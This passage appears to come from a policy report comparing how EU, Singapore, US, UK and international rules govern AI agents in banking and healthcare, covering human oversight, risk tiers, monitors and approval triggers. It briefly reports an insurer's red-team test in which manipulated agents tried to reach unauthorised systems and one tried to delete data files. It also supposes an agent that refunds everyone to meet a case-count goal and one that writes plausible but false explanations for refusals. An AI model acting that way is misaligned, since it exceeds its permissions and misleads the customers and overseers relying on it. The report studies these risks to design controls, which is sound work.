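These dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that were in force by late July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The general date was previously 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amending law attributes the compliance problems behind the change partly to delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for assessing systems. As of December 2026, then, no bank or hospital has to meet the Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems.

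Systems on the market or in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. It is unclear whether replacing an agent's underlying model counts as a significant change, so a bank that updates its agents every few months can't be sure of staying exempt.

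The categories depend on a system's purpose, not its autonomy. The bank's dispute agent pays out money without approval, but it is probably not high-risk, because deciding a card dispute is not assessing creditworthiness. An agent that only recommends credit scores to a loan officer is in a listed category despite its low autonomy. A listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow preparatory task. But a system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, according to *High-risk AI systems* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, so this exemption will rarely help a lender.

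William Fry's *High-risk AI in financial services* explains that, under the European Commission's classification guidelines, a system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if one of its functions is. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* describes these guidelines as a draft. If the final version keeps this rule, a bank assistant that books meetings, answers questions and assesses borrowers would be high-risk even when it is only booking meetings. The bank would do better to give credit assessment to a separate agent.

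For electricity, whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on the meaning of "safety component", which the amendments narrowed. Under the amendments, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely to optimise performance or automate work do not qualify, so an agent that schedules power plants to save fuel may fall outside the category. It is less clear whether an efficiency agent qualifies if its failure could endanger people. The earlier definition, which appears in Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)*, expressly included such components, so an energy company should check the amended wording before it relies on the label "optimisation".

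### What providers and deployers must do

The EU AI Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own lending agent has both sets of duties.

The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

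- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state

The provider has to design for a safe stop, since a deployer that buys the agent may be unable to add one later.

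The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' duties. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. When an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that it is being used.

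A financial institution meets the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in EU financial services law, and it keeps the logs as part of its existing records. It must still assign competent overseers.

Breaches of Article 14 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover, according to myctrl.tools' *Art. 14 Human Oversight*. A weaker duty, to take measures to support staff's AI literacy, already applies to every provider and deployer, whatever the risk of the system. Before the July amendments, they had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy.

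### An agent that takes thousands of actions a day

Suppose a bank's lending agent decides 3,000 loan applications a day and takes ten actions on each, such as fetching a salary record or paying out the loan. If a proper review takes 90 seconds, reviewing every decision would take 75 hours a day, and reviewing every action would take 750. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee this agent, but it does not define the word or set separate rules for agents. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary published by In Principle, similarly finds that the Act clearly calls for oversight but is much less clear about the specific duties of those who use AI.

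Article 14 does not appear to require a person to approve each decision. The best support for that strictest reading is that overseers must be able to override or reverse the output "in any particular situation", but being able to reverse any decision is different from having to approve all of them. Article 14 also has a specific rule for remote biometric identification, under which at least two people must normally verify each match before anyone acts on it. Much of that rule would be unnecessary if the article already required approval of every output.

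People must be able to reverse an agent's individual results, as well as monitor and interrupt it. A looser reading, under which a supervisor needs only a dashboard and a stop button, covers only monitoring and interrupting. A supervisor who can see only that the agent refused 900 applicants today can't correct the one refusal that came from a misread salary.

*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a forum hosted by the Commission, argues for evidence of oversight at each tool call, because a series of actions that each look harmless can add up to a loss even if the model passed every test before launch. The post does not represent the Commission's view, and it assigns Article 14's duty to deployers, although the article is mainly about how providers design their systems. The concern about sequences is sound, but separate evidence for each call doesn't resolve it.

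Software will have to do much of the monitoring. In a comment on *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, from the same forum, one user doubts that many firms will have employees supervise every decision and expects monitoring agents to do it. Another predicts that the Act will in practice require oversight that someone can reconstruct afterwards. Monitoring agents and reconstructable oversight are both useful, but neither is sufficient under Article 14, which requires that "natural persons" can oversee the system while it is in use. A monitoring agent can choose which cases a person sees, but it can't replace that person as the overseer.

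The most plausible reading therefore lies between having people approve every decision and having them only watch a dashboard. People need to be able to see patterns across decisions, inspect and reverse any individual decision, and stop the agent before it does serious harm. Large payouts also need prior approval or a delay, because the bank may not be able to recover the money. Planting errors on purpose would show whether staff find and reverse faulty decisions in time.

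This interpretation could be wrong. The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on both articles, and technical standards may define oversight more precisely. EU data-protection law may also require a person to be involved in some refusals, whatever Article 14 means.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore launched IMDA's framework at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The version published in May incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies.

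The framework has four dimensions:

1. Assess and bound the risks before building the agent.
2. Make people meaningfully accountable for it.
3. Use technical controls and processes throughout its life.
4. Give users the information and training to use it responsibly.

IMDA treats these as a cycle, so a firm that finds an anomaly during monitoring should reassess the risks and perhaps tighten the agent's limits.

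The risk assessment in the first dimension also considers factors beyond autonomy, data access, scope and reversibility. The impact of an error also depends on how much error the task can tolerate. Its likelihood also depends on how complex the task and the whole system are, and on whether an outside company provides or operates the agent. Access to external systems increases both impact and likelihood, because an agent can leak data to them and pick up malicious instructions from them.

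IMDA gives no weights or thresholds, and each organisation decides whether it can accept the remaining risk. This flexibility suits a framework for every industry, but two banks could both follow the guidance and reach opposite conclusions about the same agent.

IMDA is more definite about how to set limits. It prefers access controls that block an action over instructions that tell the model to avoid it. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA recommends more monitoring or human review. For example, if a bank's card system can't enforce a refund limit, a clerk would have to approve the refunds.

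Under its advice on checkpoints, a yes or no is enough to approve a simple request, such as access to a database, but a reviewer may need to edit a complex plan before the agent starts. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear.

Standing approvals need similar care. At Tencent, a developer can approve a type of command once so that the coding agent stops asking about it. If a later command resembles the approved type but looks suspicious, the system can ask again. A bank that lets staff approve routine payments to a supplier in advance could likewise ask for a new approval when the supplier's account number changes.

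#### Tiered limits at MSD and GovTech

The pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels of agency based on factors such as their permitted actions, human oversight and access to data. Agents at the lower levels go through a light review, and those in the middle need an AI impact assessment. Agents at the higher levels go to the company's enterprise architecture reviewers and are tested where appropriate. MSD is also building runtime enforcement software and will not enable the higher levels until it is in place. By default, agents in outside vendors' products can act only within those products, because the vendors may not have tested them across several companies' systems.

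GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, is widening access to its coding agents in stages. In the first phase, only its own employees could use them, only on lower-risk systems, and without connections through the Model Context Protocol. Meanwhile, GovTech set up central logging and tested a sandbox for approved connections. The second phase gradually opens access to developers at other agencies, then to outside contractors, and allows more connections.

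IMDA's framework does not grade an organisation's maturity, but MSD and GovTech have both limited their agents according to their own readiness. MSD is waiting to finish a control, and GovTech widened access as it built the means to monitor it. These examples make it more credible that organisations can work this way. They are weak evidence that doing so reduces harm, because the organisations supplied the accounts themselves and the framework reports no comparison of incidents before and after.

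### NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework dates from 2023 and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Its recommended outcomes include an inventory of AI systems, documented processes for human oversight, and a way to deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly. It applies to AI in general, and each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate. A firm can hire someone to assess its work against the framework, but NIST offers no certification.

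NIST's newer work deals with agents more directly. Besides its draft paper on agents' identities, NIST has proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to single agents and groups of agents. In 2026 it also began an initiative on agent standards, covering security and how agents work with one another. This work could eventually specify which access controls a bank should use, whereas the 2023 framework mainly describes what the controls should achieve.

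ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections. Independent bodies can certify that an organisation meets them. A certificate is good evidence that the organisation has a process for finding and fixing problems with its AI, but it doesn't grade the organisation's maturity or certify any particular agent.

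AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also works on insurance for agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Certification combines an independent audit with technical tests designed to make the agent fail, which are repeated while the certificate is valid. A buyer can learn more about a product from this certification than from ISO/IEC 42001. Because the company works on insurance, it has a reason to look for tests that predict real losses, but it also gains commercially when more vendors seek certification.

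### How the texts scale controls

| Text | By autonomy | By consequence | By maturity | Legal force | Audit or certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes, mainly through categories of use | No | Binding, with high-risk duties from 2027 and 2028 | Conformity assessment, sometimes by an outside body |
| Singapore's framework | Yes | Yes | No | Voluntary | No certification |
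| NIST's framework | Not explicitly | Yes, through the firm's own risk assessment | No | Voluntary | Assessment possible, no certification |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not explicitly | Yes, through the firm's own risk assessment | No | Voluntary unless a contract or rule requires it | Certifies the management system |
| AIUC-1 | Indirectly, through what the agent can do | Partly, through tests for particular harms | No | Voluntary unless a contract requires it | Certifies the agent |

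These texts consider consequences more consistently than any other factor, but none of them sets an autonomy limit based on an organisation's governance maturity. A bank that adopts such a limit therefore does so by choice, and it can't expect good governance to reduce its duties under the Act.

Article 26 comes closest to a maturity requirement, because it requires deployers to have competent overseers with training, authority and support. Once the duty applies, a bank without such people can't lawfully use a high-risk agent, even one that only recommends credit scores. Buying a certified product doesn't meet the duty, because neither certificate covers the bank's own staff. An AIUC-1 certificate covers the vendor's agent, and the vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how the vendor manages AI.

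## Finance

An agent's mistake at a bank can become expensive within minutes, because transactions happen faster than anyone can review them. But the bank can often compensate the customer with a refund plus interest. It also records every payment for accounting and legal reasons, so it can usually establish what an agent did, if not why. Some harms are still hard to repair, such as a family losing a house because a bank wrongly refused them a mortgage.

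Banks had controls for automated decisions long before AI agents. Model risk management means testing a model before use, having people who didn't build it challenge it, and monitoring whether it still works. Many firms also divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence". *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) applies this division to agents. The business unit that uses the agents is the first line, and is responsible for what the agents may do and how customers fare. Risk and compliance staff, the second line, set policy, challenge the unit's figures and oversee the containment of faulty agents. Internal audit, the third line, independently checks whether the controls work.

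Banks have a head start in overseeing AI agents because they already employ people to challenge models. Those employees may know little about agents, though, and US guidance on models no longer covers how to treat an agent.

### US guidance on models

From 2011, US banks managed their models under guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with new guidance. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13.

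The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The guidance covers the development, validation, monitoring and governance of models, including those bought from vendors. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it.

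The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these technologies are new and changing quickly. If an agent makes a lending decision by gathering an applicant's documents and obtaining a score from a conventional credit model, the guidance covers the score but not the agent. A bank could validate the model thoroughly and still make a bad loan because the agent entered the wrong salary.

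There is a reasonable case for the exclusion, since traditional validation works best when a model stays the same between tests and answers the same question the same way, and many agents do neither. But banks are using agents anyway. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, criticizes the fact that bankers have to sort out concerns about agents on their own. In April the agencies said they planned to request information on how banks use AI, including agents.

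### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI, and announced it in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is misleading because the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything previously called artificial intelligence, including ordinary chatbots, and for its future promise. This usage follows an executive order published in October. The OCC also discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of AI, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

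The framework has sixteen components in six pillars. The examples in the last column apply the components to the agent that pays a bank's suppliers.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Example for the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | Pay approved suppliers, but never add one |
| Risk | What happens if its action is wrong | Money goes to a fraudster |
| Control | What prevents harmful or unauthorised actions | Payment caps that software enforces |
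| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | A named executive and staff who answer alerts |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | A rehearsed stop and a manual process for urgent invoices |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Drill results and an internal audit |

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the factors that may affect how a bank classifies the risk of each use. They are the consequence of the decision, its reversibility, its effect on customers and finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how well people can explain its output, its origin, the scope of its permissions, and its links to other systems. A bank may assess these before deployment and again after any significant change.

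The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse increase. The OCC adds that risk may depend on consequences, human oversight and the "transfer of agency" (roughly, how much power to act the bank has given the agent) rather than on technical sophistication. In its example, a simple, rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

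That example also shows a weakness in the April guidance, whose definition of a model excludes software that follows fixed rules. A program that pays every invoice with a valid order number would probably fall outside that definition, even if nobody called it an agent. Yet it could pay a fraudster who had obtained a list of valid numbers. A bank that reviews only its models could easily miss this program, so it should also look for any software that can move money.

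The framework includes illustrative risk tiers but gives little guidance on how to combine the factors when they conflict. Liu and colleagues put an agent in the top tier if it has even one maximum score. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues similarly would not let low scores elsewhere offset access to payments or the power to take irreversible actions.

The OCC's definitions of human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight match the ones used here. The right form of oversight may depend partly on how many actions the agent takes. For more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may also document and test how it would detect a failure, suspend the agent and recover. These arrangements may have to cover outside agents too, such as a customer's AI assistant that logs in to pay bills.

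The OCC's framework is weaker than ordinary supervisory guidance. The OCC states that it creates no expectations or enforceable standards for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), banks don't have to use it to assess themselves. A bank would still be unwise to ignore the framework, because examiners may well base questions on it, but they can't cite the bank for failing to follow it.

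Examiners can still cite existing rules. A bank must lend fairly, protect customers' data and operate safely whether a clerk or an AI agent does the work. OCC guidelines from 2014 also set minimum standards for how large institutions govern risk.

Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state bank supervisors published a guide in September 2026, with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so the guide could reach many more institutions than the OCC's framework. Most state-supervised banks are small, and a small bank may not have to think about agents until a state examiner asks for a list of them.

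Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter regulation of low-risk AI. Her position fits the OCC's principle, provided that banks judge risk by what an agent can do.

### International practices for agents

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published its final guidance on AI on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the guidance's twelve voluntary practices. Four concern the whole organisation: strategy, accountability, risk management and the ability to adapt. The other eight cover the life of an AI system, including the initial risk assessment, data, testing, human oversight, security and suppliers. Larger institutions and critical uses may need more extensive safeguards.

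One of the FSB's case studies shows why testing should include deliberate attacks. At a large life insurer, testers manipulated agents into trying to reach unauthorized systems. One agent tried to delete data files. The insurer found the problem before it could harm customers, but the case can't show how often such attempts would succeed in normal use.

The final version is stricter on agents than the draft published in June. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. A bank might require approval for any payment over $10,000, the first payment to a new supplier, or a change to a supplier's account number. As with other limits, software outside the model should apply these triggers.

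The FSB also dropped a recommendation that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents don't reason like people and "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". The comparison had some value because an agent, like an employee, needs its own login, limited permissions and a manager who answers for its work. But it misleads a manager who has to predict what an agent will do. An employee told to clear the backlog of disputes by Friday would know not to refund everyone, but an agent might do so, especially if its instructions define success only as the number of cases closed.

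Comparing an agent to a clerk also encourages too much trust in a good record. A clerk who has handled 500 refunds correctly probably understands refunds well enough to notice something odd about the next one. An agent with the same record might fail on a slightly different case, and every copy of it would fail in the same way. So it makes sense to keep only the parts of the comparison that deal with access and accountability.

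Regulators differ somewhat on how much they expect from human approval. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB considered overall accountability more important than human approval. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* likewise describes the June draft as a response to the limits of human review at scale. These views are compatible with approval triggers if the triggers are rare enough for people to take each request seriously. Accountability can't replace the triggers, because naming a responsible executive does not itself stop a payment, although it gives that executive a good reason to install a control that will.

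The FSB's practices are not binding, but the law firm Skadden expected the draft to influence supervisors (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). A bank that operates in several countries may therefore find it easier to follow the practices everywhere than to wait for each supervisor to adopt its own version.

### The UK and Singapore

In November 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a webpage for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed and scale. Firms must work out which of these activities need authorisation and consider how well their systems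 would withstand a failure.

Some products need authorisation when they launch, and others may need it later as they develop. Suppose a technology company offers an agent that explains different kinds of loan. If the company later lets the agent apply for a loan on the user's behalf, the company may have started arranging credit, which is a regulated activity, even if the underlying model is the same. A company that adds tools to its agents every month therefore needs a legal check for each release, as well as security tests.

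Existing duties continue to apply to firms that are already authorised. *FCA warning on agentic AI* (Professional Adviser, 2026) reports the regulator's reminder that these duties stay with the business and its senior managers. They include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O’Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA has also said agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The webpage is guidance, but the duties behind it are binding, so a firm could break the rules through an agent without contradicting anything on the page.

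In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk at financial institutions, covering AI agents as well as older models. The proposal asks firms to keep an inventory of their AI, apply controls throughout its life, and judge how material each use is by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. A firm relies more on an AI system when the system has more autonomy and people check less of its work. MAS guidelines aren't law, but MAS can consider whether a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk.

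This makes the Singaporean approach firmer than the OCC's, at least in form. A bank in Singapore that disregarded such guidelines could expect a worse assessment, while the OCC has told US banks that its framework imposes no requirements. Nobody has compared how often agents fail under each system, so it is unknown whether the difference leads to better controls.

### Binding limits on automated trading

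Automated trading offers a precedent for stricter rules. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market-access rule, Rule 15c3-5, for brokers that send orders to an exchange or let customers do so through them. The broker's controls must block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, falls outside set limits on price or size, or appears to be a duplicate.

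The broker must generally keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, so it can't simply rely on a customer's software. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The rule applies to an order regardless of what produced it, so the limits are compulsory if a broker lets an AI agent trade shares, even though no supervisor has written them with agents in mind.

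A software failure at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, shows what can happen without effective limits. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, staff installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August 2012, incoming orders reactivated that function, and it kept sending orders to the market because it no longer detected when a customer's order had been filled.

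The router made more than four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million. Under the exposure formula for autonomous agents, that is roughly 89,000 trades a minute at an average loss of $115 each. At that rate, Knight would have lost about $10 million if it had stopped the router after one minute.

Knight had some controls, but they weren't connected to anything that could stop the orders. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. The firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but reaching it didn't block further orders. Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that worked, which let the old function run there too.

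The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market-access rule. The rule was already in force at the time of the failure, so a binding limit doesn't help if a firm fails to implement it. The fine was far smaller than the trading loss. Still, the rule gave the SEC a specific requirement to enforce, whereas an examiner using the OCC's framework could only ask a bank whether its payments agent had a limit.

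A similar rule seems workable for agents that make payments. It could require a preset limit on total payments, software that blocks any payment that would exceed it, and annual certification by an executive. Software can check a payment's amount and recipient, much as it can check an order's price and size. A rule like this would be much harder to write for lending, where refusing a loan can cause harm without exceeding any numerical limit.

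### Agents that pass their checks and discriminate together

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues at the Spanish bank Santander's AI lab simulated such a problem. They created 200 credit agents and two groups of applicants who were equally likely to repay. One group had "thin files" (short or sparse credit histories), so the agents' estimates of their creditworthiness were less certain. The typical error was 0.65 for this group and 0.30 for the other.

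Each agent lowered its estimate to allow for this uncertainty:

adjusted score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty

Suppose an agent estimates two applicants at 0.60 each and its caution is 0.3, the average starting value in the simulation. The applicant with a full credit history gets 0.60 − 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.51. The one with the thin file gets 0.60 − 0.3 × 0.65, or about 0.41. If the agent approves anyone above 0.45, it approves only the first. Doubling the agent's caution would double the difference between their scores.

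The check on each agent tested only whether it treated applicants with the same adjusted score the same way, and every agent passed every time. But a shared signal about loan losses gradually made all the agents more cautious, and the gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 percentage points to 41. The researchers then added a monitor that measured the gap across all the agents. Whenever the gap exceeded 5 points, the software reduced the authority of a tenth of the agents and corrected the rest, which held the gap at 5.2 points.

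Much of the problem would exist with only one agent, although the paper's title presents it as a problem with groups of agents. A single agent using this formula would also approve fewer people with thin files, and a bank that compared approval rates would notice. The local check failed mainly because it tested consistency after the disadvantage was built into the score. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues accept that the simulation is mainly about shared signals and uneven data, and does not show agents conspiring or otherwise interacting strategically.

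Looking at all the agents together still makes gaps between groups easier to detect. If one agent decides on 50 applicants from each group, a true gap of 10 percentage points is about the size of the expected random variation, so it can't be confidently distinguished from chance. Across 200 such agents, with 10,000 applicants in each group, the same gap is about 14 times the expected variation. A bank that divides its lending among many agents, or gives each branch its own, could miss a pattern that would be obvious in the combined data.

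The fix would be harder in practice than in the simulation, where the software could measure the gap exactly and immediately. Outside mortgages, US lenders generally aren't allowed to ask applicants about their race, so a bank would often have to estimate which group each applicant belongs to. The simulation also doesn't measure how much profit or speed the bank would lose. A thin credit file isn't a legally protected characteristic, but young people and recent immigrants are more likely to have one. Collecting better evidence about these applicants, such as their rent payments, would address the cause of the gap.

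Banks have an uneven legal incentive to check their lending for discriminatory effects. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues point out that legal risk under US fair-lending law can depend on the effects of a bank's lending as a whole. However, the OCC stopped examining banks for unintended discriminatory effects in 2025. Deliberate discrimination remains illegal, and supervisors elsewhere may take a stricter view of outcomes. A bank that wants to lend to everyone who would repay also has a commercial reason to check.

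#### A monitor for changes in behaviour

The same researchers tested an earlier kind of warning, which compares the mix of decisions that the agents make with the mix that the bank expects. They call the measure *M*₂:

*M*₂ = 1 − *D* / log 2

*D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. *M*₂ is 1 if the observed and expected decisions match perfectly and 0 if they don't overlap at all.

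Suppose a bank expects its agents to approve 60% of applications, refer 25% to staff and refuse 15%. If the agents start to refer only 10% and refuse 30%, *M*₂ falls only to about 0.96 even though refusals have doubled, so the bank would need to set its alarm carefully. The measure can also miss a serious change. If the agents refused more women and fewer men while the total stayed the same, *M*₂ would still be 1 unless the bank tracked the two groups separately.

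In the simulation, this monitor gave a median warning of 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that watched only for prohibited actions. But the researchers had designed the agents' behaviour to change in harmless ways for 70 steps before the prohibited actions increased, so the early warning was largely built into the test, as they more or less acknowledge. A bank could reasonably add such a monitor, but shouldn't expect 65 steps' notice of a real failure.

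### A credit agent and a fraud agent

Some banks already use AI both to assess borrowers and to detect fraud as it happens, according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). An agent that assesses borrowers needs very different controls from one that detects fraud, even if both use the same model at the same bank.

| | Credit-decision agent | Fraud-blocking agent |
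|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Minutes or days | About a second |
| Mistake that hurts a customer | Refusing someone who would repay | Blocking a genuine payment |
| How the bank learns of it | Perhaps never | The customer objects, often within minutes |
| What people do | Approve large loans and doubtful refusals | Monitor the agent, help customers and approve account closures |
| Main limits | Amount per loan and total lending per day | Length of each block and share of payments blocked |
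| Fallback | Staff work through a queue | A simpler program with fixed rules |

Suppose the fraud agent checks a million card payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It blocks 800 of these, along with 0.5% of the genuine payments, or about 5,000, so roughly six out of seven blocks are mistakes. If a person had to spend 90 seconds reviewing each block before it took effect, the bank would need 145 hours of review a day, and shoppers would have left the till before anyone reviewed their payments.

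The agent should therefore block payments on its own, a high level of autonomy. The bank can make this safe by limiting the agent to holding one payment and messaging the customer. The payment goes through if she confirms it through a secure channel. Closing her account or freezing her salary for a week is a much bigger step, so it needs a person's approval.

The bank also has to limit what the agent can do in total. At this volume, a fault that blocked every payment would stop about 700 a minute, or more than 10,000 in 15 minutes. Software could suspend the agent if it blocked more than 2% of payments in five minutes, which is more than three times its usual rate. A program with fixed rules should then take over immediately, because otherwise the bank would have to approve every payment, including fraudulent ones, or block them all. Staff should also check whether a rise in blocks comes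 from customers' own shopping agents, whose behavior may look enough like fraud to trigger the suspension.

The credit agent has more time to act, so the bank can use an approval gate. It could let the agent approve loans of up to $10,000 that meet written criteria and send larger ones to a loan officer. Refusals need at least as much attention. If the agent refuses 900 people a day and a proper review takes ten minutes, the bank would need 25 reviewers working six hours each to check them all. It could instead review the 200 refusals closest to the threshold and 50 chosen at random, which would take seven reviewers.

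These reviews matter because refusals produce little evidence. The customer usually tells the bank when the fraud agent blocks a genuine payment, but if the credit agent refuses someone who would have repaid, the bank never sees the repayments and the refusal looks prudent in its records. A bank can learn more by approving small loans to a few randomly chosen applicants just below the threshold. Even then, it may take a year or more to find out who repays, so the bank should extend the credit agent's autonomy more slowly than the fraud agent's.

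The law treats credit decisions and fraud detection differently. A US lender that refuses credit must generally give the applicant the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender should take these reasons from the factors that determined the decision, because an agent asked to explain a refusal may write a plausible but wrong explanation. The EU's AI Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk but exempts fraud detection from that category.

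The fraud agent can also be unfair, for example by blocking foreign-born customers' payments twice as often as other people's. Each customer may see only an occasional nuisance, so the bank should compare mistaken blocks across groups, as it does with loan refusals. It can do this sooner than for credit, because customers confirm within days which blocks were wrong.

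## Healthcare

A hospital can't undo an overdose the way a bank can refund a wrong charge. Clinicians are also personally responsible for their medical decisions and can lose their licences over bad ones. Some hospital software is legally a medical device, depending on what its maker intends it to do.

US law could treat the same AI model as a medical device in one use and not in another, depending on what the agent does. Suppose an agent reads a diabetic patient's blood glucose results. If it only books her a follow-up appointment, it is doing office work, which the law excludes from device regulation. If it lists treatment options for her doctor, it is exempt as long as it meets four criteria. If it tells the patient how much insulin to inject, it is a device.

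### The US test for a medical device

In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed decision-support software that meets all of four criteria from the legal definition of a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interprets those criteria. This guidance dates from 29 January and replaced a version that was about three weeks old. It isn't binding, so a developer may satisfy the statute in another way.

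| To be exempt, the software must | Meets the criterion | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors | Reads a radiologist's written report | Reads the scan itself |
| Display, analyse or print medical information | Uses a single blood glucose result | Uses a stream of readings from a glucose monitor |
| Support or give recommendations to a health professional | Lists treatment options for a doctor | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient |
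| Let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations | Shows how the patient matches a treatment guideline | Sounds an alarm for a possible stroke |

The FDA reads the third criterion as covering software that offers options rather than instructions, so its 2022 guidance treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device. The agency now says it won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software may suggest a particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider. This policy doesn't cover urgent decisions, so software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can qualify, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours can't.

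The law firm Frier Levitt says the updated guidance provides much-needed clarity. The guidance still gives developers less security than an exemption would, because the software legally remains a device and FDA could change its policy. Developers also have to judge whether only one option is appropriate, and doctors often disagree about that.

### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

The fourth criterion distinguishes doctors who use the software's advice from those who merely pass it on. FDA bases the criterion partly on automation bias, which it expects to be worse when people have to act quickly, so software for time-critical decisions fails the criterion no matter how clear its explanations are.

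The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's inputs, logic, data and test results in plain language, and that the software point out missing information about the patient. One of its examples is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the doctor has plenty of time to decide. The tool is still a device, because the doctor can't see which details it took from the patient's record or which of them most influenced the suggestions.

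This test is hard for an agent built on a language model to pass, because the explanation it writes may not be the real reason for its recommendation. The developer's best chance is probably to have the agent cite a published guideline and the facts in the record that match it. The doctor can then check the recommendation on its merits, even if nobody can say exactly how the model produced it. FDA might not accept this, because it also wants doctors to understand how the software applied its logic.

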